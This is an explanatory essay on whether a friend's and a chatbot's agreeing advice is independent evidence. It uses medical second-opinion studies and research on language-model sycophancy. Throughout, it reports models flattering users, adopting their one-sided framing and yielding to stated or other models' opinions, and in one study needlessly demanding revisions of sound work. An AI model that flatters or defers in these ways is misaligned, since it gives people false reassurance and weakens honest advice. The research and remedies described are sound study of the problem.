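Ruth went to Helen before she asked the chatbot. Someone who asks the chatbot first may never ask a friend. That person can't overcount agreement between the two, but also won't hear any objection the friend might have raised.

Ibrahim and colleagues asked 592 people to describe a personal situation and name someone they would normally go to for advice about it. Participants then discussed the situation with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot and answered questions about talking to the person they had named. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked the situation through enough, by 0.26 standard deviations. They also expected to need more effort to make the person they had named understand them, by 0.18 standard deviations. Both differences were somewhat larger when that person was a friend or relative than when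 it was a romantic partner.

These effects are small. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 40% of the people who used the sycophantic chatbot would still have felt less finished with the subject than the average person who used the neutral one. The experiment also measured how people felt right after the conversation, and some of them may still have called their friend that evening.

The three-week study followed 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal topics with an assigned chatbot in 12 sessions. People who used a sycophantic chatbot were still more willing to ask friends and family for advice than to ask the chatbot, but by a smaller margin than people who used a neutral one. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social interactions, at 5.5 compared with 5.7 on a seven-point scale, but spent no less time with other people. They might have talked to friends about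 other things but not about the question they had already settled with the chatbot, and a measure of social time wouldn't show this.

If people often skipped asking a friend once a chatbot had reassured them, friends would hear mostly about the plans people still doubted after asking the chatbot. The reassured people wouldn't hear from any friend who knew them well enough to object.

### The missing experiment

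None of these experiments gave people advice from both a real friend and a chatbot. Lu and colleagues used a stranger instead of a friend, Cheng and colleagues tested one advisor at a time, and the panels consisted only of AIs. A direct test would have to measure how much agreement between a friend and a chatbot is worth as evidence, and how much people think it is worth.

To measure how much a chatbot's second opinion adds to a friend's, researchers could recruit people who have just committed to something that will succeed or fail within a few months, such as a course or a side business. Each person would tell a friend about the plan and type the same account into a chatbot, and both would say whether it was a good idea. The friend would also give the researchers a private opinion, to show whether they had been lenient in person. Once the outcomes were known, the researchers could count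 how often the friend and the chatbot had both approved a plan that failed.

The study needs people who are already committed to their plans. Otherwise the advice would influence which plans went ahead, and nobody would learn how the abandoned ones would have turned out. But friends may be kinder about a decision that is already made. The study would also have to be large. Researchers would need nearly 400 failed plans to estimate, to within about 5 percentage points, the share that both advisors had approved.

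Testing how people interpret the agreement requires a second part in which participants are randomly assigned to three groups. All of them would hear a friend approve of their plan and then read an approving reply from another source, with the same wording in every group. The first group would be told that the reply came from a person who had seen only the participant's account, and the second that it came from a chatbot that had seen only that account. The third would be told that it came from a chatbot, but not what the chatbot had seen. Participants would estimate how likely the plan was to work out before hearing from the friend, after hearing from the friend, and after reading the reply.

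If people see chatbots as a neutral check, their confidence should rise more after the chatbot's reply than after the person's. If they forget that the chatbot heard only their side, confidence should be higher in the group without the reminder. In Ruth's example, people who allowed for the shared pressure would finish at 61% confidence, those who thought both advisors lenient but independent at 69%, and those who thought the chatbot candid at 86%. If individual answers typically vary by about 20 points, groups of 100 would be enough to detect an 8-point gap four times out of five.

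A final group should hear the friend approve and the chatbot object. People who distrust chatbots might look well calibrated when both advisors approve. Only an objection from the chatbot would show whether they had allowed for the overlap or were just ignoring the chatbot.

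## What medical second opinions show

Nobody has checked whether a friend and a chatbot miss the same things, but medicine offers the nearest thing to that experiment. Second opinions are routine there, and some patients get one without asking. Many breast screening programmes, including Germany's, require two radiologists to read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) independently, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The correct diagnosis also often becomes clear later. If both radiologists clear a woman and a tumour appears a year afterwards, researchers can re-examine the image to see whether the two missed the same thing.

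### How often the diagnosis changes

*Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals*, a 2017 Mayo Clinic study, compared the initial and final diagnoses of 286 patients whom primary care practices had referred to the clinic in 2009 and 2010. The two diagnoses were the same for 36 patients (about one in eight). The final diagnosis was a more precise version of the first for 188 patients (about two-thirds) and distinctly different for 62 (more than a fifth).

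These patients were not typical. Mayo Clinic explains in its account of the research that doctors often recommend a second opinion because the symptoms are unusual or the condition is complex. A family doctor has little reason to refer a patient with a sprained ankle to a specialist centre.

The figures differ when patients ask for the second opinion themselves. Meyer, Singh and Graber (2015), in *Evaluation of outcomes from a national patient-initiated second-opinion program*, studied a company that provided free second opinions as an employee benefit, with specialists working from patients' medical records. The specialists completed about 6,800 opinions in two years, according to Becker's Spine Review's *Second opinions often result in diagnosis or treatment changes*, and 41% of the patients mainly wanted help choosing a treatment, while 35% had doubts about the diagnosis. A systematic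 review, *Patient-initiated second medical consultations*, reports that the program's specialists confirmed the diagnosis in 57% of cases, clarified it in 17% and changed it in 15%.

The second doctor left the diagnosis unchanged for 13% of patients in one study and 57% in the other. Much of the gap probably comes from how definite the first opinion was. *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine* covers 173 patients, and earlier doctors had settled on a diagnosis for only 15% of them. For the rest, the "second opinion" was the first real answer, as a chatbot's advice is for someone who has asked nobody else.

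Advice about what to do seems to vary more than diagnoses. Among lung cancer patients in one study in the systematic review, first and second opinions differed on diagnosis in 9% of cases and on treatment in 37%. Ruth's question is closer to a choice of treatment, since two people who agreed on every fact about the start-up could still disagree about whether she should go.

None of these percentages measures how often the second opinion was better. Graber and co-authors wrote that its accuracy on follow-up "is generally unknown", in a passage that MDLinx's *Do second opinions truly avert misdiagnosis?* quotes. Suppose two doctors are each right about 85 patients in 100, and both are right about 75. Each is then right about 10 patients whom the other gets wrong. If every patient switches to the second doctor's diagnosis, 10 patients gain a correct diagnosis and 10 lose one. The gains and losses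 balance for any two equally accurate doctors, however often they disagree. A high rate of change benefits patients overall only if the second doctor is more skilled than the first or has better information, as a specialist centre that runs its own tests usually does.

A confirmation is just as hard to interpret. Medical records normally contain the first diagnosis, so the specialists who confirmed 57% of the diagnoses had probably seen them beforehand. Whether that matters depends on how much a first opinion influences the next doctor who reads it.

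### How far a first opinion pulls the second

Joann Elmore of the University of California, Los Angeles, and colleagues measured this pull in a randomized trial published in 2022. The participants were 149 dermatopathologists, who diagnose skin disease by examining tissue under a microscope. They read slides from 90 biopsies of pigmented skin growths, which ranged from harmless moles to invasive melanoma.

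Each pathologist first read a set of slides without seeing anyone else's opinion. More than a year later, they received the same slides again without being told so. This time they saw another doctor's diagnosis for a random selection of the cases. For the rest, they read that no first diagnosis was available, according to UCLA Health's *Want a second opinion?* The diagnoses they saw were real and came from qualified dermatopathologists. But the researchers always picked one that was more or less severe than the pathologist's own earlier diagnosis, according to the University of Washington's *Pathologists giving second opinions are influenced by knowledge of first diagnosis*.

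The cases without a first diagnosis are essential for comparison, because pathologists change their minds about these slides anyway, and those changes could otherwise be mistaken for the influence of a first diagnosis. *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists* cites earlier research by Elmore's group in which general pathologists who read the same slides twice agreed with themselves only 67% of the time and with each other 55% of the time.

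Pathologists' diagnoses shifted toward the first opinion they saw, according to AJMC's *Second Opinions Likely Influenced by Initial Dermatopathology Diagnosis* (2022), which covers 5,322 readings. Pathologists who saw a more severe first opinion were 1.52 times as likely to raise their own diagnosis as those who saw none (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 1.73). Those who saw a milder one were 1.38 times as likely to lower theirs (1.19 to 1.59). For example, if pathologists would have raised 20 diagnoses in 100 without seeing a first opinion, they would raise about 30 after seeing a more severe one.

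MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known* reports that a more severe first opinion swayed pathologists even when their original diagnosis had been correct, and any move away from a correct diagnosis is a new mistake. Such an opinion made them 1.96 times as likely to raise the severity of a correct diagnosis and 1.46 times as likely to raise that of an incorrect one. The confidence intervals overlap, so the trial doesn't show that pathologists who are right are easier to sway.

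Before the trial, some pathologists had said that first diagnoses did "not at all" influence them in their own practice. The first opinions swayed them too. The researchers thought the true effect might be even larger, partly because some participants may have kept notes from the first round. But Kathleen Kerr, the trial's senior author, speculated that the effect was large because these biopsies are so hard to diagnose. Ruth's question is also hard, so a first opinion could sway her advisors a lot.

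### What blinding does and doesn't improve

Blinding the second doctor, so that they don't know the first diagnosis, made almost no difference to accuracy when the same research group tested it. *Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions* (Kerr, Longton and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of having three dermatopathologists diagnose each of 100 biopsies. In one, all three worked blind. In the other, the second doctor saw the first one's diagnosis, and the third saw both. The combined diagnosis was whatever at least two of them chose or, if all three differed, the middle one on a five-step scale of severity.

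| | All three blinded | Later readers saw earlier opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Combined diagnosis was correct | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| All three agreed | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| All three agreed, among cases where the combined diagnosis was wrong | 19.0% | 29.9% |
| All three gave different diagnoses | 9.4% | 4.6% |

A single pathologist was right 65.3% of the time, so both methods improved accuracy by about the same amount. But the doctors agreed more often when they could see each other's opinions. Based on the figures in the table, about 6 in every 100 blinded trios were unanimous and wrong, compared with 9 in every 100 trios that weren't blinded. Unanimous diagnoses were therefore right about 88% of the time in blinded trios and 85% in the others. The third doctor was also more confident after agreeing with the first two, by about half a point on a six-point scale, and tended to be more confident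 even when all three were wrong.

The expert panel had classified one biopsy in the study as invasive melanoma, the most serious class. Of the sixteen trios who could see earlier opinions when they read it, seven reached a combined diagnosis at least two classes milder, two of them unanimously.

These results fit with Elmore's. A first opinion from an experienced pathologist is right about two times in three, so deferring to it corrects some mistakes and causes others. Elmore's trial was bound to make the harm obvious, because the opinion shown to readers always contradicted their own, so it was wrong whenever they had been right. In ordinary practice, the gains and losses seem to roughly cancel out.

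Whether Ruth should tell the chatbot what Helen said depends on what she wants from it. If she wants the best single answer, Helen's view might improve it, especially if Ruth passes on the reasons. But Ruth wants to know how much to trust their agreement, and telling the chatbot makes that agreement weaker evidence. Suppose again that Helen approves 90% of good plans and 60% of bad ones, that the chatbot approves 80% and 50%, and that the two are independent. If both approve, Ruth should be 71% confident in the plan. Now suppose that hearing of Helen's approval turns half of the chatbot's refusals into approvals. The chatbot then approves 90% of the good plans Helen liked and 75% of the bad ones, so Ruth should be only 64% confident. Hearing of Helen's approval makes the chatbot 1.5 times as likely to approve a bad plan, an effect about as large as the upward pull on the pathologists.

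Findings about pathologists may not apply fully to chatbots, and how strongly another opinion sways a model probably varies between models. In the debates over Reddit posts, for example, Claude gave way to GPT-4.1 far more often than the reverse.

Kerr and colleagues suggest that hospitals combine the two methods. The second doctor would read the slide blind, and the doctors would discuss the case only if they disagreed. Their agreement would then remain informative, and they could still use what the first doctor noticed to resolve a disagreement.

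### When several doctors beat the best one

Ralf Kurvers of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and colleagues studied when two or three opinions are better than one good one. They used more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors, who had each judged the cases separately. The researchers combined the judgments by computer, taking either the majority's verdict or that of the most confident doctor. According to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, which describes the 2016 study, a group outperformed its best member only if the members were about equally accurate.

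If three independent doctors are right 85%, 80% and 75% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time, which is better than any of them alone. If they are instead right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time, the majority is right only 83% of the time. This is worse than the best doctor alone, because the two weaker doctors outvote the best doctor's correct diagnoses more often than they overrule the wrong ones.

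However, people can't follow the best doctor if they don't know which one that is. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found the same pattern for X-rays and MRI scans of the lower back. It recommends pooling decisions when nobody knows how good the individual readers are, because the group is still more accurate than its average member. Ruth likewise doesn't know whether Helen or the chatbot is the better judge.

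Pooling doctors' judgments can work well even in small groups. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) found that the pooled diagnoses of as few as two doctors, who worked on online cases separately, were more accurate than those of individual doctors, and that accuracy kept rising up to groups of nine. Groups of non-specialists even outperformed individual specialists on cases from the specialists' own field. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) found that pooled judgments of mammograms caught more cancers than single radiologists did.

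But pooling opinions can't correct mistakes that most of the group would make. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* compares ways of choosing up to three pathologists for 240 skin biopsies. Specialists misclassified the fewest biopsies, and general pathologists the most. Yet no strategy made diagnoses much more consistent for melanomas that were confined to the top layer of skin or had only just spread beyond it. Presumably these slides look ambiguous, and another pathologist would see the same ambiguity.

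### Combining doctors with language models

The best evidence against the worry about Ruth comes from the research on pooling. If a person and a language model make different mistakes, a friend and a chatbot could be a better pair of advisors than two friends. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) found that people and language models complement each other in this way in medical diagnosis.

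The researchers took 2,133 written case descriptions from an online platform for doctors, along with more than 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses that doctors had submitted. They gave the same descriptions to five language models and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses. A program then merged the lists. A diagnosis earned more points the higher it ranked on a list, and more if the list came from a source that had done well on other cases.

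Adding one model to one doctor gave better results than either alone. Even the worst model, which was less accurate than the average doctor, usually helped a little. Adding one of the two best models to a group of doctors helped more than adding another doctor did. Some of that advantage could reflect skill, since four of the five models outperformed the average doctor. But skill can't explain why adding a single doctor improved the combined list of all five models, which on its own had beaten 85% of the doctors.

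The doctors could contribute because they often succeeded where the models failed. Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis was missing from its list in 34 to 54% of cases, and an individual doctor had listed it in 30 to 38% of those cases. The models also agreed with each other more than with the doctors, especially when both sides were wrong. This is the pattern one would hope for in Ruth's advisors, and it suggests that asking a friend and a chatbot is better than asking two chatbots.

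Even so, the doctors' and models' errors were correlated. An individual doctor listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases, and would have done about as well on the cases a model missed if their errors were independent. On those cases, however, doctors listed it at most 38% of the time, evidently because cases that are hard for a model tend to be hard for a doctor too. Doctors and models differed enough to help each other, which requires much less than independence.

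The method also depended on features that Ruth's conversations lack. Doctors and editors wrote and checked the case descriptions, and the editors confirmed that each one contained enough information to reach the right diagnosis, whereas Ruth left out the eight months. The doctors and models answered separately, and a program combined their answers using weights learned from cases with known solutions. People who combine answers in their heads may do it badly, like the radiologists who treated AI predictions as independent of their own information.

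Agreement between advisors is also stronger evidence when a question has many possible wrong answers. The medical terminology that Zöller and colleagues used contains more than 83,000 disorders, so two diagnosticians who are both wrong will usually name different ones. Suppose two independent diagnosticians are each right 60% of the time and, when both are wrong, name the same disorder one time in 20. When they agree, they are right about 98% of the time. If the question is instead whether to take a job, there are only two options, so two wrong advisors always agree. When two equally accurate, independent advisors agree on that question, they are right only 69% of the time.

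The size of the gain is also uncertain. Zöller and colleagues consider it an upper bound on what hospitals could expect, because the editors may have favoured instructive cases over the most common and the rarest ones. The models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, date from early 2024 or before. Adding a doctor helped the best of them least, so it may help current models less. Under Kurvers's condition, the pair could become less accurate than the model alone if one member became sufficiently more accurate than the other and the weights didn't reflect the difference.

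Still, this result should make us doubt that learning from human writing is enough to make language models err in the same way as humans. When both had a fair account and no one to please, their mistakes differed in useful ways. If Helen and the chatbot tend to be wrong about the same plans, that may be due more to what Ruth told them and how she told it than to any similarity between them.

### AI as a second reader in breast screening

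The best test with real patients, rather than written cases, is MASAI, a Swedish trial described in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI software first gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist then read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

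*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) gives the trial's main results. The trial counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result but before the next appointment. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (HealthDay, 2026). The trial showed that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse than the standard method, which was its aim. It was too small to establish that AI was better on this measure, as Gommers and colleagues acknowledge in a passage that Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes.

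Other results do favour AI. Radiologists with its support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and did 44% less reading. False alarms did not rise significantly. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper from July 2026, reports that screening with AI also caught a significantly higher share of all cancers, by 6.7 percentage points. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women found a smaller difference in detection, 6.1 against 5.1 per 1,000, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

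A 44% cut in reading means that only one radiologist read the scans of nearly nine in ten women in the AI group. For most of them, AI replaced the second human opinion, and screening got no worse and probably better. That is encouraging for anyone who asks one friend and one chatbot instead of two friends.

However, the software worked alone while the radiologist could see its marks, so their readings were not independent in the way that two blinded readers' are. Lund University, which ran the trial, describes the marks as detection support and doesn't specify whether radiologists looked at the plain image first. If they saw the marks first, their agreement with the software could partly reflect the influence that Elmore found in pathologists. That wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of cancers they find, just as seeing earlier diagnoses didn't make Kerr's pathologists less accurate. But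 it would make a radiologist and an AI agreeing that a scan is clear less reassuring than two separate verdicts.

In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI served as an independent third reader. If its score passed a set threshold, the case went to a meeting of radiologists even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than two radiologists alone, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Both designs improved on standard practice, but no randomized trial has compared them, so it isn't clear how much radiologists gain or lose by seeing the AI's opinion.

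### Where the comparison fails

In medicine, people can find out who was right. A screening programme can count the cancers each radiologist misses and give that radiologist more training, or a computer program can give their vote less weight. Helen may have advised five friends about their careers in her whole life, and she couldn't easily learn from the results. If Ruth takes the job and regrets it, neither of them will know whether she would have regretted staying even more.

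The difference is only one of degree, because some diagnoses are also hard to check. For the skin biopsies, the "correct" answer was the consensus of three experts. Kerr and colleagues point out that for rare, ambiguous growths, only years of follow-up, or possibly detailed genetic testing, could show who had been right. But the experts had at least seen the same slide as everyone else, and the patient hadn't prepared it to make a mole look harmless, whereas Ruth chose what Helen and the chatbot would see.

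A pathologist also has no need to please the patient. The participants in these studies knew little more about each person than age, sex and where on the body the sample came from. They never met the patient and couldn't tell from the slide what the patient hoped to hear. Medical studies can therefore show how opinions influence each other and how often people and models make different mistakes, but they show almost nothing about two advisors who are both trying to be kind.

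Pathologists may also share a bias, but toward severe diagnoses, whereas Helen and the chatbot are more likely to agree that nothing is wrong. The participants moved more readily toward a severe diagnosis than toward a mild one, and Elmore thought this was because they were afraid of missing something. Doctors who share that fear will sometimes agree on a cancer that isn't there, and the patient may have unnecessary surgery.

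## Ways to get a more independent opinion

A hospital can blind a second pathologist by leaving the first diagnosis off the form. Ruth has to do this herself by changing what she tells her advisors. The change that helps depends on why Helen and the chatbot agree, and removing one cause of their agreement usually leaves the others in place.

### Keeping the first opinion out

What Helen said can sway the chatbot if Ruth mentions it, much as first diagnoses swayed the pathologists. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, measured this effect in 14 models that anyone can download, using about 42,600 factual questions with short answers. Each model answered every question first with no opinion attached, then with a correct or an incorrect one. Averaged over nine topics, an incorrect opinion made the models abandon 19.5% of the answers they had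 got right. A correct opinion made them fix 53% of the answers they had got wrong.

As with the pathologists, a first opinion can correct some of a model's mistakes and cause others. On the questions that models found hardest, an incorrect opinion turned 44% of their right answers wrong, compared with 12% on the easiest.

The wording also mattered. Incorrect opinions lowered accuracy the most, from 57% to 28%, when the user wrote "we think" and asked what "we" thought the answer was. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may change the task, because it attributes the opinion to the model as well. Crediting the opinion to an expert had the next largest effect and lowered accuracy by 16 points. Opinions the user expressed with doubt had the least influence.

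Ruth should also leave out which answer she wants. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) gave nine downloadable models the same situations with different opening lines. Some were Reddit posts whose readers had blamed the writer. A plea for reassurance made the models side with these writers 15 percentage points more often, while a request for an independent judgment made them do so only 4 points less often. On statements with unsupported assumptions, the two effects were about equal, at 22 and 20 points.

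Before asking anyone, Ruth could write down how likely she thinks the plan is to work, and why. This gives her a reliable record of her earlier doubts, though it doesn't make the chatbot more independent. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) cites research on hindsight showing that people are bad at reconstructing what they thought before they learned something. If Ruth writes 60% after talking to Helen and 90% after the chatbot's reply, she can ask what the chatbot told her that justifies the 30-point increase. She may, however, cling to her first figure, as participants did in one of Yaniv's calorie tasks.

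### Separate judgments with a tie-breaker

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure in which a person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

If each person is right with probability p_H and the AI with probability p_AI, and all their errors are independent, then

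accuracy = p_H × p_AI + p_H × (1 − p_AI) × p_H + (1 − p_H) × p_AI × p_H

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, the AI is wrong and the tie-breaker sides with the first person. In the third, the first person is wrong and the tie-breaker sides with the AI. If each person is right 70% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, the total is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168, or about 83%. A majority vote of all three would be equally accurate, but with this procedure the second person is needed in only 38% of cases.

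Berger and colleagues compared this with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. They used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on matters such as skin cancer, fake videos and whether offenders would be rearrested. They simulated the procedure by combining judgments that people had made without AI advice, so nobody actually followed it. It was more accurate than ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points (4.45 on average). It needed a tie-breaker in 22 to 49% of cases.

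The gain came from disputed cases, where people who received advice mostly stuck to their own answers. They accepted the AI's advice only 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. Tie-breakers sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong. Because the AI was right more often than not in these disputes, the tie-breakers did better overall. But on cases the AI got wrong, the tie-breaker procedure was about 12 percentage points less accurate than ordinary advice.

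These figures also show that errors were not independent, as the formula assumes. If they were, the tie-breaker would be right equally often whichever of the first two had made the mistake. But tie-breakers did slightly worse than a coin flip when the AI was wrong, even though the first person had got those cases right. The AI evidently tended to make mistakes on cases that also mislead people. The measured gains come from real judgments, so they don't depend on the assumption, but someone who used the formula to predict them could overestimate them.

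The main difficulty for Ruth is that the procedure stops at any agreement, so it would stop after Helen and the chatbot both said "go for it". With two lenient advisors, she most needs a third opinion when both approve. With the approval rates used earlier for Helen and the chatbot, two independent approvals justify 71% confidence. If a candid, independent third advisor's answer multiplies or divides the odds by 4, approval would raise Ruth's confidence to 91% and an objection would lower it to 38%.

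### Correcting a one-sided story

Advisors who never hear each other's views can still hear the same slanted account. One suggestion is to ask a question instead of stating a belief. In *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten matching statements that varied in certainty and in whose opinion they expressed. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied, and two AI graders scored the replies for sycophancy.

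Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, and replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Statements with "I am convinced" drew more sycophancy than those with "I believe", which drew more than plain statements. Having the model turn the statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. Part of the gap between questions and statements may come from the scoring, since a bare question contains no opinion for the model to agree with.

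Phrasing a request as a question made less difference when people described their own problems. *Sweet Talkers* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash on 300 requests for romantic advice, rewritten as statements, questions, commands and conditional sentences. The grammatical form had no systematic effect. The models' answers depended more on whether the request presupposed that the writer was right, and this effect grew after the follow-up "Are you sure?"

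The two results are compatible if what matters is the belief a message conveys. "Why is everyone so negative about my leaving?" conveys Ruth's view as clearly as a statement would. "Should an accountant with nine years at a hospital join a start-up for lower pay and some shares?" reveals much less of it.

Telling the story in the third person seems to make a model less comforting without making it question the story. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *ELEPHANT*, a set of tests for social sycophancy, using Reddit posts whose writers were at fault. GPT-4o had comforted or validated these writers 76 percentage points more often than human commenters did, and the third person cut this gap to 32 points. But the gap in how often it accepted the writer's framing rose slightly, from 34 points to 41. When GPT-4o judged both sides of the same conflict, the share of conflicts in which it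 cleared both fell only from 40% to 35%.

Ruth could instead give the chatbot both sides and hide which is hers. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, with a full account from each party. The prompts differed only in the order of the accounts and in which one carried the label "my side". GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model then had to choose a side. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the label alone changed GPT-4.1's odds of choosing a given party by a factor of about 11,000, and it had an even larger effect on Qwen. (The factors are so large because models are often almost certain of a one-word answer.)

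A model can't favour the user if the parties have neutral labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q", because it doesn't know which one is the user. When Christian and Mazor gave each model the verdict of a copy that had seen only neutral labels, GPT-4.1 followed it in 79% of cases and Qwen in 85%. Both models were generally more likely to follow the verdict when it favoured the user. So if Ruth gets a blinded verdict, she shouldn't then tell the chatbot which side is hers and ask it to reconsider.

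She could present her choice as a disagreement between one person who thinks the accountant should leave and another who thinks she should stay. But she would have to write both cases and might write the case for leaving with more care.

Ruth could also retell the story from the founder's side, which would test the chatbot. If it tells Ruth to join and then, in a separate conversation, tells the founder that hiring her would be unfair to her, its first answer depended on who was asking. Writing the new version may help more than the test, because rewording can't make up for a missing fact, and a founder describing the company has to say how much money is left. Ruth might then finally mention the eight months. This is a conjecture, since the experiments varied how users told their stories but didn't test whether retelling makes people add facts they had left out.

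### Making a lenient model criticise

A chatbot may be too ready to approve even when the user gives a fair account. Telling it not to flatter has had mixed results. The instruction helped in Dubois's experiments. In Christian and Mazor's tests on disputes, Qwen still strongly favoured the user, while GPT-4.1 began to favour the other party. When Cheng and colleagues told models in the *ELEPHANT* tests to be less validating, the models stopped affirming people even when affirmation was appropriate. Adding "when it is appropriate" didn't fix this, because the models then applied the instruction to nearly every message or to almost none.

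A harsher chatbot isn't necessarily a more accurate one. If an instruction makes Ruth's chatbot reject 30% of the plans it would have approved, regardless of their merits, it will approve 56 of 100 good plans instead of 80, and 35 of 100 bad ones instead of 50. The likelihood ratio of its approval is still 1.6, so an approval is no stronger evidence than before. A rejection is weaker evidence. If Ruth is initially 50% confident that a plan is good, a rejection now lowers her confidence to only 40%, instead of 29%.

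Asking for the strongest objection has a similar weakness. A capable chatbot will produce an objection to almost any plan, good or bad, so getting one has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Ruth can learn only from how good the objection is. Suppose the strongest objection is serious for 70% of bad plans and 30% of good ones, and Ruth can tell when it is serious. A serious objection should then lower her confidence that the plan is good from 50% to 30%, and a feeble one should raise it to 70%. But she has to judge the objection herself, and if she already wants to go, she may find every objection feeble.

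Models sometimes criticise sound work. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Furtmann and Gerard (2026) asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic to review 20 descriptions of clinical research methods, ten with a major flaw and ten that were corrected versions of the same descriptions. The models approved a flawed version in only 3 of 2,100 reviews. But Anthropic's models recommended major revision in 14.5% of their reviews of the sound versions, and OpenAI's did so in 48.8%.

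Even if the models recommended major revision for every flawed version, the likelihood ratio of that recommendation would be 1 ÷ 0.145, or about 6.9, for Anthropic's models and 1 ÷ 0.488, or about 2, for OpenAI's. If the odds were even beforehand, the recommendation would justify at most 87% or 67% confidence, respectively, that the methods were flawed. Approval was much stronger evidence that the methods were sound, because flawed methods almost never received it. With a lenient friend, disapproval is the stronger evidence. How much Ruth should trust a chatbot's "yes" or "no" may therefore depend on whether she asks for advice or a critical review, although she can't assume that models spot bad careers as reliably as bad research methods.

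An objection can also reflect the model's own opinion more than any flaw in the plan. In an example from *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), users leaned toward either working in pairs or working alone by default. The model offered to "pressure-test" both leanings, and both replies pushed toward the side it favoured. If Ruth asks for criticism, a chatbot that favours secure jobs could give her an argument for them that looks like a neutral test of her plan.

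Asking which facts would change the answer may be more useful. Ruth could ask how many months of money the company should have before she joins, without saying how many it has. If the chatbot's answer is twelve, the company's eight months count against the plan by a standard set before the chatbot had that figure. She could then ask the founder for the company's accounts, which are evidence from outside her own story. Cheng and colleagues suggest in *ELEPHANT* that models should ask for missing context, but they leave this to future research and note that current models do it poorly.

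Asking a chatbot to compare options makes it harder for it to approve of everything. Ruth could ask it to rank leaving now, staying, and asking the founder to wait six months, without revealing which she prefers. She should repeat the request with the options in a different order, since models can favour whatever comes first. In the closest test, reported in *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues asked GPT-4o for two opposite perspectives. Its tendency to accept the writer's framing fell from 34 points above the human rate to 16 above on the Reddit posts, and from 34 above to 9 below on open-ended requests for advice. These scores measure how readily the model accepts a user's assumptions, so they don't show that its final recommendations improved.

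### Showing when advisors share sources

Ruth can't see some kinds of dependence, however carefully she words her question. Two AI advisors in one app may be copies of the same model, or may have used the same web page. Lee and Lee propose that interfaces should show whether advisors share tools, memory or sources, and flag when several reuse the same evidence. They also suggest that an AI advisor shouldn't be able to change its position just because the others disagree, and that when it does change, users should see a short record of why.

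Lee and Lee did not test any of these features, and earlier experiments give reason to doubt that a label would be enough. Sulik's participants could see that several residents watched the same television channel, yet gave their opinions almost as much weight as independent ones. Enke and Zimmermann's participants did better after the researchers drew their attention to the overlap. An interface might therefore have to explain what the overlap means, for example by telling users that three answers rest on one article and should count as one. A fair test would compare such a message with a plain list of sources and measure whether people's confidence fell by the right amount.

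An interface also can't show dependence that its maker doesn't know about. Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes without sharing any source that an app could list, so asking a second chatbot is only a partial remedy. An app can't tell whether Helen consulted a chatbot before dinner either, so Ruth would have to ask her.

### What the remedies cost

People often need warmth, and a reply can lose it without becoming a better judgment. Someone who has had a hard year and made a sensible decision, for example, deserves to hear that it is sensible. *FIGS* (2026) describes a test with replies that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote to score as low as possible on three of *ELEPHANT*'s measures. The replies passed as non-sycophantic, but most failed a separate check on whether they gave the person the validation the situation warranted.

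People may also abandon the remedies because they enjoy them less. In the experiments on Reddit conflicts, Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred approving replies. Someone who wants comfort may not want two opposing views of a painful situation. Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic rewording could subtly change the meaning of a user's question, or make replies evasive when the user needs clear guidance.

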